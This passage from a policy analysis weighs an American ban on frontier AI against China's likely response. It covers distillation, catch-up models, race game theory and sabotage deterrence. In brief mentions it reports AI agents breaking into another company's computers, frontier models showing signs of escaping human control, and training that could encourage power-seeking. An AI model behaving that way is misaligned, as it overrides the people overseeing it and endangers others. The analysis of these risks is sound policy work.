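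Most comparisons also use release dates, which understate the American lead if American companies hold back their best models for longer. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026), one participant estimated the gap at under two months. Another replied that Anthropic already had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Moonshot had probably released its latest model within weeks of finishing it, which would make the true gap about six months. Models with restricted access can be far ahead of public ones. On a test of building cyber attacks, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and GLM-5.2 21 per cent.

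Under a ban, the leader would stop at the level of its unreleased models. These are harder to copy than released models because a rival must be able to use a model to distil it.

### How much China learns from American developers

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question for anyone planning a slowdown is what the gap would become if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, practice environments that Chinese companies buy to train their models, and the help their engineers get from American AI.

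A ban would stop new American research papers and product releases, but Chinese developers could keep distilling existing American models while those were still sold, though this would help less as their own models caught up. Emigrating researchers would still take their know-how abroad. If spies stole the weights of the last unreleased American model, most of the lead would disappear at once.

Distillation is the best documented of these channels. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's claim that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. Operators with ties to Alibaba had 28.8 million of these exchanges in about six weeks. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

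The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, about an eighth of Alibaba's total, yet Moonshot built Kimi K3. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts also credit the companies' efficiency (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

Kimi K3's weaknesses are consistent with some copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why the model does so much worse at cyber attacks than at other tasks. Mowshowitz calls it "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in the first and most expensive stage. A company that could copy American models' answers but had much less compute might show the same pattern.

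The most direct evidence that Chinese developers depend on copying American models is a delay at Zhipu. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

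One late model is weak evidence, and Zhipu did release a smaller upgrade that month. The November limits on rented chips will also slow Chinese companies, so it will be hard to tell how much of any further delay comes from the loss of distillation.

### Gan's model of catching up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how learning from a leader affects the time a follower needs to catch up. Capability starts at 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and reaches 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If *L* is the leader's capability and *F* is the follower's, then:

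monthly progress of *F* = *a* × e^(γt) × φ(*F*)/φ(0) + δ × (*L* − *F*)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a* and grows with the follower's supply of chips, at rate γ over time *t*. The factor φ(*F*)/φ(0) represents how much better AI speeds up research, which is tenfold between capability 0 and 1. The second term is learning from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap each month and stops when the follower catches up.

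After the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes. The follower therefore slows down, and the leader stays ahead for longer than the lead it had when it stopped.

In Gan's main case, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Gan took the 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project's judgement, not from a measurement. The 81 per cent was not measured either, but is the share required in the equation to turn a six-month lead into a 12-month catch-up.

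A follower that had as much compute as the leader and did not need to learn from the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the six-month lag because compute has grown since the leader was at the follower's stage.

### A worked example

The effect is easier to see if research speeds stay constant. In this example, one unit of progress equals a month of the leader's work before it stopped. The leader halts six units ahead of a follower that has been advancing one unit a month. An independent follower makes all its progress through its own research. A dependent follower makes 0.2 units a month through its own research and also learns 13.3 per cent of the gap each month from the leader's work, which is 0.8 units when the gap is six. The last column shows a dependent follower that also loses all access to the leader's work on the day of the halt.

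| Months after the halt | Gap: independent follower | Gap: dependent follower | Gap: dependent follower, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 12 | Already ahead | Almost 0 | 3.6 |
| Time to catch up | 6 months | 12.1 months | 30 months |

The dependent follower takes ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ to catch up, where *G* is the gap when the leader stops. Here that is ln(5)/0.133, or 12.1 months.

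The difference is even larger after the follower has caught up. The dependent follower then has only its own research, so it advances at a fifth of the leader's old pace. Two years after the halt, the world's best AI would be 2.4 units beyond the leader's final level, compared with 24 units if the leader had never stopped. That is a delay of almost 22 months, compared with six months if the follower were independent. A real dependent follower would probably speed up as it gained chips and better AI tools.

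A leader that slowed down instead of stopping could stay ahead indefinitely by matching the follower's own research speed, which here is a fifth of its old pace. In Gan's full model, the leader could do this by devoting less than 1 per cent of its compute to research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it little time to respond if the follower sped up.

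### Is 12 months realistic for China?

China may have more research capacity of its own than Gan's main case assumes. In that case, the follower does as much research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. On the estimates given earlier, Chinese companies own about 7 per cent as much compute as the five largest American owners, and have nearly 20 per cent as much when smuggled and rented chips are included.

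Gan also modelled stronger followers. One whose research speed corresponds to about 7 per cent of the leader's compute catches up in 9.1 months, and one at about 18 per cent catches up in 7.6 months. If Chinese developers use their chips as productively as American developers do, and devote a similar share to research, eight or nine months is a better estimate than 12 of the time they would need to close a six-month lead. The November chip rule could lengthen that time by reducing the compute they can rent.

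American companies could also make their work harder to copy. In Gan's main case, halving the rate at which the follower learns adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, adds 1.5 months.

### When slowing down at home increases the danger

Gan also uses the model to ask whether slowing the leader makes the world safer while the follower races. In the starting scenario, again from the AI Futures Project, a leader developing at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With the follower racing too, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 per cent.

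Some domestic safety rules make this worse. A cap on the leader's monthly risk reduces the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe to 65 per cent but raises the global chance to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous stage. That gives the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, time to reach the same stage.

A complete halt does much better in this model if it is temporary and the leader uses it for safety research. Such a halt, lasting 12 months, lowers the global chance of catastrophe to 29 per cent. If the leader gives all its compute to customers instead, the chance is 71 per cent and the follower overtakes the leader. The Sanders–Casar pause would not require companies to spend any compute on safety.

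All these figures assume that the first country to reach the highest level can prevent a catastrophe caused by the other. Without that assumption, the 12-month halt lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 per cent to 94. The model therefore gives little support to a unilateral halt unless the leader can resume, finish first and then protect everyone from its rival's AI.

### Why a joint pause might have a time limit

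If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but each can keep adding chips. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to pass the leader's frozen level. If it restarted after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would have to discover the cheating and respond.

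The two countries would have to monitor each other more intensively to deter cheating as the time to respond to it shrank. Eventually the monitoring would cost more than they gained from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which is 18.9 months into the pause. Even before then, monitoring would be far from perfect, because inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time to make cheating not worth the risk.

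Small changes in the assumptions greatly affect how long the agreement could last. If monitoring cost half as much, the limit would be 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. Requiring both countries to do equal, verified safety research would extend it to 25.5 months. The more evenly matched the countries were, the sooner the agreement would fail. If the follower got 41 per cent of its early progress from the leader instead of 81 per cent, the limit would be 2.5 months.

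Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration and says some have no evidence behind them. If the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent, as in the racing scenario, the leader's threat to resume is not believable at first, because the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than join such a dangerous race. In that case, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, starting once safety research has made a race less deadly.

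The time limit exists because compute keeps growing, so a treaty that also froze the number of chips would remove the limit. Plan A includes a five-year pause but would let data centres keep growing. For the pause to last that long, monitoring would have to be much cheaper than Gan assumes, or the gain from cooperating much larger.

### What measurement would settle it

The most useful number would be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American work. With a six-month lead and constant research speeds, China would catch up in 8.3 months if that share were 50 per cent and in 15.4 months if it were 90 per cent. Benchmark scores alone cannot show the share, as SCSP acknowledges, because a copied ability and a home-grown one can earn the same score.

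An experiment could measure how much distillation helps. A laboratory would train two copies of the same model with equal compute, use American models' answers to train only one of them, and compare the two on private tests. This would miss the value of borrowed ideas and returning researchers. To capture more of the total effect, analysts could compare Chinese companies that lost access to American models with others that had never relied on them, using the dates when models finished training rather than when they were released. They would also need to know how much compute each company had, or they might mistake the effect of the November chip rule for the effect of no longer being able to copy American models.

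## Would rival states race on or stop?

A ban would achieve far more if Chinese leaders responded by stopping frontier AI development too. Nobody can know in advance whether they would, but game theory shows what their decision would depend on, and Chinese officials, companies and state media revealed a good deal about their aims in 2026.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

People who argue that a state has to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes it with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the American government's payoff and the second is the Chinese government's.

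| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing pays each government more whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred a joint stop.

In a trust game, racing alone is worth less than a joint stop, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it had built:

| | China stops | China races |
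|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each government now does best by copying the other. If the American government puts the chance that China will stop at *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the United States should stop if *p* is more than a half. A ban in one country could have a large effect here, because it would show the other government that a joint stop was possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same ban would let the rival get its best payoff by racing on.

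*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model in which competing developers give up safety to gain speed. In the model, developers may take greater risks if they know more about one another's progress. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states are instead in a trust game. They argue that a race makes both a great-power war and a loss of control over AI more likely. For example, a government would have a reason to attack first if it believed that its rival was about to gain complete military superiority. They conclude that even a state that cared only about its own interests should prefer mutual restraint.

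Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change two of its payoffs. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing brings several dangers and solving one would leave the others. Even perfectly obedient AI could help a military find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would weaken nuclear deterrence. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, since a developer that can't stop without falling behind gains little from learning that its model is dangerous.

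They then reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build very capable AI might not be able to dominate the others. To do so, it might need a large lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the model or sabotaging the project.

These changes do not quite produce a trust game. If China stops, the United States now gets 3 whether it races or not, but if China races, the United States still gets 1 by racing and nothing by stopping. It would therefore race if it had any doubt that China would stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter, but here the result depends on the tie between racing alone and stopping together. A government could have good reason to trust its rival only if racing alone were at least slightly worse than a joint stop.

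Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. The case for stopping first depends heavily on the second claim, but they make no assumption about it in their tables. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

### When the leader stops and the follower doesn't

The two tables treat the countries as equals, but the United States would be stopping from in front. A model published in May 2026 allows for this. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have two states, a leader and a follower, that each choose to race or pause. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model has four main variables:

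- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, compares a catastrophe with a safe win. If *C* is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Both states suffer it, whoever caused it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the better the follower's chance of an upset.

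A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and one that pauses and wins never does. Racing also adds 0.15 to a state's capability relative to a rival that pauses. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With *B* = 0.15/σ, each state stops once *C* reaches a threshold. The last two columns of the table below give the thresholds for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

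| Decision | Threshold for *C* | Gap of 0.2 | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops if the follower stops | (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) − 1 | Always stops | 1.59 |
| Leader stops even if the follower races | (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1 | 1.35 | 8.86 |
| Follower stops if the leader stops | (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*P* − 1 | 3.56 | 1.59 |
| Follower stops even if the leader races | (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*P* − 1 | 16.4 | 8.86 |

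Roussel and colleagues identify four possible outcomes. In "preemption" both states race, and in "safe harmony" both stop. In "trust" they could both race or both stop, depending on what each expects the other to do. In "subversion" the leader stops and the follower races.

Two evenly matched states both race if *C* is below 1.59, play a trust game if it is between 1.59 and 8.86, and both stop if it is above 8.86. With a gap of 0.2 between them, the trust game disappears, and both race if *C* is below 1.35 and both stop if it is above 3.56. Between those values, the leader stops and the follower races, which is the closest of the four outcomes to a ban by one country.

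For example, if *C* is 2, the payoffs with a gap of 0.2 are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Follower stops | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by stopping and the follower does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent and the follower wins 12 per cent of the time. If only the follower races, the chance of catastrophe falls to just under 6 per cent, but the follower wins 38 per cent of the time. The leader accepts a greater chance of losing to make catastrophe much less likely, while the follower accepts some risk of catastrophe because it would otherwise have little chance of winning.

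However, the pause in this model is much milder than a ban. A leader that pauses while the follower races still wins 62 per cent of the time, because it can go on to build superintelligence slowly and safely. A permanent ban would leave the follower without a rival, so it could develop superintelligence carefully for a payoff of 1 instead of rushing for 0.55. China would then probably win safely, which some American governments might prefer to a dangerous race.

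That result assumes that careful development carries no risk, which many supporters of a ban would deny. If superintelligence had a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe however slowly anyone built it, an American ban would reduce that chance only if it persuaded China to stop or delayed China long enough for safety methods to improve.

### How far to trust the model

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Those answers concern advanced AI in general and do not measure how much more dangerous a race would be than careful development.

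The assumed risk of racing also affects which outcome the model predicts. If the risk were 5 per cent, the leader in the worked case would stop once *C* reached 0.47, but the follower would not stop until *C* reached 5.93, so the one-sided outcome would cover a much wider range of *C*. At 30 per cent, the one-sided outcome would disappear, and the states would play a trust game if *C* was between 1.79 and 4.31. This is because the model ties risk to speed, so a state that takes twice the risk gets twice the advantage. Nobody knows whether real developers can trade safety for speed at that rate.

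The authors limit the model to two states because so few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect that adding more states would make stopping harder. Two states may be a fair simplification for a ban that lasts a year or two, but a longer ban would give other countries time to become serious competitors. Each state in the model also chooses only once, whereas a real government could stop, watch its rival and then change its mind. The gap has no unit of time, so it is unclear whether a lead of several months is closer to 0.05 or 0.5.

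Even so, two changes in the model could make a follower more willing to stop. If losing safely were less bad, with *W* falling from 1 to 0.7, the follower in the worked case would stop at 2.19 instead of 3.56. A leader could therefore encourage restraint by convincing its rival that the leader would not use AI to dominate it. Greater doubt about how to build superintelligence would also help, since doubling σ reduces the follower's threshold to 1.57.

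The most important number is Chinese leaders' estimate of *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but most of their evidence comes from the United States and Britain. It includes American opinion polls and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration did not require any of them to stop developing it.

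### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Several American specialists doubt that the Chinese government's main aim is to reach superintelligence first. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that the two countries were running different races. American companies want the most capable system at any cost, while China wants "to maximize reach" by giving away models that are cheap and good enough for most purposes. Lohn warned Americans against assuming that Chinese leaders share their fixation on the frontier. Beijing blocks American AI services and has accepted a chip shortage to protect its own industry. Those would be odd choices for a government determined to reach superintelligence first.

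Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology, called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* He meant that Chinese leaders consider AI transformative but mainly want to use it in factories, hospitals and government offices. R. David Edelman, a former White House adviser who also spoke on the podcast, agreed about the aims but thought the idea of a race was more deeply built into Chinese policy than American policy. In the United States, he said, the idea often served to justify decisions already made.

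If Lohn and Chan are right, Beijing would give up less by stopping short of superintelligence than Washington fears. But a country can approach superintelligence without making it a national goal. A Chinese company that wants to sell better software agents will keep improving its models, and the American ban would remove its strongest competitors. A Chinese government interested only in the adoption of AI might have no reason to forbid those improvements until something went wrong.

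Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and opponents of a ban have cited it as proof that China would carry on. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post suggests that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence to the same degree. If so, Chan's description was already becoming outdated for the companies by November, even if it still fitted the government.

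Beijing could probably restrain these companies, as its treatment of Manus showed. Alibaba's plans are therefore good evidence of what would happen if the Chinese government did nothing, but weaker evidence of what it would decide.

### What Chinese officials and state media say about the danger

Chinese authorities have begun to openly discuss losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about in September. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a government safety framework, which warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In early November, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

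On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also argued that no single country's safety controls would be adequate, because such risks cross borders. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

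Supporters of a ban can find encouragement in the essay, which suggests that at least some people close to the leadership put a high value on the model's *C*. Qing Yuan also blames distrust between the great powers for the lack of cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Barnett and Scher hope a costly American halt would reduce this kind of distrust.

But the essay never calls for a slowdown. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published separately on Qiushi's website (求是网), recommends leaving reasonable room for industry to experiment, drawing safety red lines and letting each country choose its own way of regulating AI. It also recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A ban on frontier development would be one of the most sensitive subjects.

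An earlier commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), explicitly rejects stopping. It was published in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and discusses who should take the blame if AI escapes control. Zhong argued that refusing to develop or use AI was certainly not the answer, and that governments should improve their oversight while development continued. Zhong blamed the incident partly on an American approach that left too much to the market, so a reader could conclude that the danger lay in American carelessness and that Chinese developers could safely continue.

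Qing Yuan's main example of distrust in the Qiushi essay is American export controls, so the essay may be a plea for cooperation or an attempt to have the controls lifted. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the warning may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. China also presents itself as the champion of poorer countries that want more access to AI, and in 2026 it founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Beijing would find it awkward to tell those countries that nobody should build better models.

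Chinese leaders might also misread an American ban. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Leaders might interpret a ban the same way, or suspect that a secret military programme was continuing. A ban would be harder to misread if the law expressly covered the armed forces and let outsiders confirm that the largest training runs had ended.

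### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington from 24 September, less than two weeks after rejecting Amodei's call for a slowdown. The two governments set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that the governments did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might prevent disputes from escalating.

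During a ban, China could use the incident channel to warn Washington quickly if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, and the two governments could compare what they knew. The channel would not show either government what the other was training, so it could not replace verification.

American officials were careful to limit what the talks might lead to. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi told his hosts that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explains that neither leader went further because both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said that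 AI is valuable in their competition with each other.

They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. This could confuse later negotiations, because a treaty banning "super intelligence" in that sense would ban chatbots and spam filters. Negotiators would need a technical definition, such as a limit on the number of computing operations used in training.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*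 (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks, according to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

None of these agreements limits what either country may train. Both sides give up little by promising to keep a human in charge of a missile launch, because neither wants a machine to start a war, but they would give up a great deal by promising to stop frontier development. The leaders also have other disputes to settle. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports continuing friction over AI chips and a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

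Xi's calls for coordination are only weak evidence of how China would respond to a ban. Beijing can ask for restraint without giving anything up as long as Washington refuses it. If an American government stopped first, Chinese leaders would have to choose between joining it and taking the lead, a choice they did not face at either summit.

### Could another country take over the work?

If the United States and China both stopped, a third country might try to continue. It would need electricity, chips, researchers and a government prepared to defy both.

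Electricity already limits where companies build. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a commentary on AI and its governance, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) writes that OpenAI suspended a large project in north-east England in April 2026. The site would have held between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips. Industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in America, and a grid connection can take three to eight years. Even so, 31,000 chips as fast as an H100 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months, so Britain could carry out a single run of that size without becoming a major centre of computing.

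Britain seems unlikely to race on. Its government has proposed an international compact on keeping AI under human control, and Britain would probably be among the first countries the United States asked to join a halt.

France has a better case for developing frontier AI on its own. It has plentiful nuclear power and an established developer in Mistral, and its government would face less domestic pressure over electricity prices. Edelman found that many Europeans at the Munich Security Conference were worried about depending on American technology. A French government might see an American ban as a chance to end that dependence.

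In southern Finland, the Dutch company Nebius is building a 75-megawatt site with room for 60,000 AI chips. If each chip ran at the working speed of an H100, together they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. But according to Zhou Li, Europe imports 60 per cent of its AI chips from Nvidia, so Washington could cut off much of the supply for a second, larger site.

The Gulf states have money, energy and the Stargate UAE project, but they are the least able to defy the United States, which supplies their best chips and helps defend them. Russia's government would feel little obligation to respect an American ban, and Sberbank and Yandex both develop AI models there, but sanctions have restricted the country's access to advanced chips since 2022. Russian developers are more likely to build on Chinese open-weight models than to overtake them.

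For the first few years, then, China is the only country that could plausibly continue at the frontier against American wishes. It might also attract some of the people an American ban put out of work. Lohn writes that Beijing has recruited AI researchers with generous talent programmes and pressured some to return, and that unwelcoming American policies have already helped.

### Stopping a rival by threat of sabotage

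A state that had banned frontier AI at home could try to stop it abroad by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name and the reasoning come from nuclear strategy. If any state seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Expecting this response, states would not try to build superintelligence.

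RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) proposes something similar for the United States alone. It argues that Washington could find a forbidden data centre by its power consumption and threaten it with a targeted cyberattack, while offering China a deal that might make the threat unnecessary.

The threat of sabotage could deter the follower even if sabotage were not certain to succeed. In the worked case with *C* at 2, the follower gets 0.21 by racing against a paused leader and 0.12 by stopping. If it believed that sabotage had more than a 43 per cent chance of ending its project, stopping would be the better choice. That calculation leaves out the danger that an attack would start a war.

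A ban would change how deterrence works. Under the original proposal, each side has a project that the other can attack. After a ban, the United States would have no such project to lose, which might make it readier to strike. Its threat to do so would also be more credible, because closing its own leading laboratories would show that it feared superintelligence. But China could still retaliate against the data centres that run ordinary American AI services, or against power stations and ports.

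The threat would also weaken with time. As China's models improved and American ones did not, Chinese engineers could find and fix more of the flaws that American hackers relied on. Under a ban, the United States would therefore become less able to enforce restraint through cyberattacks just as Chinese developers approached the level of AI it wanted to prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study but raise several objections. Sabotaging data centres would not stop researchers from finding better training methods. Once those methods let developers spread a training run over many small sites, saboteurs would have no obvious target. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but probably could not halt it permanently.

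It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage. Few have had a decisive effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, and laboratories will improve their defences. If covert methods failed, only missiles would be left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was training there, and the country it attacked might have nuclear weapons.

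Deterrence also requires China to know roughly which projects would provoke an attack, but neither side can measure how close a project is to superintelligence. A published limit on training runs would be clearer, although American intelligence agencies would still have to judge from outside whether a site had exceeded it. At the Sanders–Casar threshold, they might be looking for an 11-megawatt facility in a country with many larger ones.

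Preparing for this kind of conflict could make AI more dangerous. Each state would want systems that could break into its rival's computers, resist attack and seek advantage over a powerful opponent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that training models this way would encourage the power-seeking that makes people fear losing control of them. The Sanders–Casar bill lists hacking as a dangerous trait, so the American government might also need an exemption from its own ban to threaten a foreign project with its best AI tools.

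## Past bans on commercial technology and where the work went

Governments have restricted promising commercial technologies before, and in several cases researchers have tracked where the work went and how fast. China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest parallel to a ban on frontier AI, because mining, like frontier AI development, uses specialised chips and large amounts of electricity.

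### Cryptocurrency mining in China

Bitcoin miners run chips built only to guess numbers. Whoever first finds a number that solves the current puzzle earns new bitcoins, so a miner's income depends on how fast its machines can guess. Analysts measure this speed in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses. In June 2021 the Chinese government banned mining, calling it an "extremely harmful" industry that threatened the country's plans for carbon neutrality, according to Morris (2022).

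The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimates where miners are by using location data from mining pools, whose members combine their guesses and share the rewards. The pools in its sample had about 37 per cent of the world's mining power, as Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, explains. The centre's figures show each country's share before and after the ban:

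| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

China's share had been falling since September 2019, when it was 75.5 per cent, so some of the American growth would probably have happened without a ban.

The August shares also make the move abroad look faster than it was, because the total had shrunk. World mining power fell by 38 per cent in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) puts China's mining power in May at 70.9 EH/s, or 44 per cent of the total. The rest of the world therefore had about 90 EH/s in May, and it had about 121 EH/s by August. Even if all the extra machines had come from China, only 43 per cent of the lost capacity had reappeared after two months. The rest took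 longer, partly because miners had to ship their machines overseas in containers. The world total had almost recovered by late December.

After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, its reported mining power was zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it unlikely that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. More probably, many Chinese miners had never stopped and had used foreign internet addresses to hide their location. If so, the zero for July and August was wrong, and some of the apparent growth abroad was really in China. By January 2022 China's mining power was about 40 EH/s, more than half its level before the ban.

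Covert Bitcoin mining has continued in China. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, uses a different method from Cambridge's and ranks China third in the world, with 12.2 per cent of mining, or about 115 EH/s. That is more than China had before the ban, though modern machines make many more guesses for the same electricity. Enforcement in Xinjiang has reduced the figure by 8 per cent over the past year.

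Judged by the same tests as an AI ban, China's ban on cryptocurrency mining partly failed at home and delayed mining worldwide by little more than half a year. But mining was unusually easy to move and hide. Each machine works independently, so a miner can run a few in a shed or thousands in a warehouse. Machines cost a few thousand dollars each, and Chinese manufacturers would sell them to anybody. Beijing wanted the industry gone, so it let owners ship their equipment abroad. A frontier training run is much harder to move or hide, though that would change if developers learned to spread it across many small sites.

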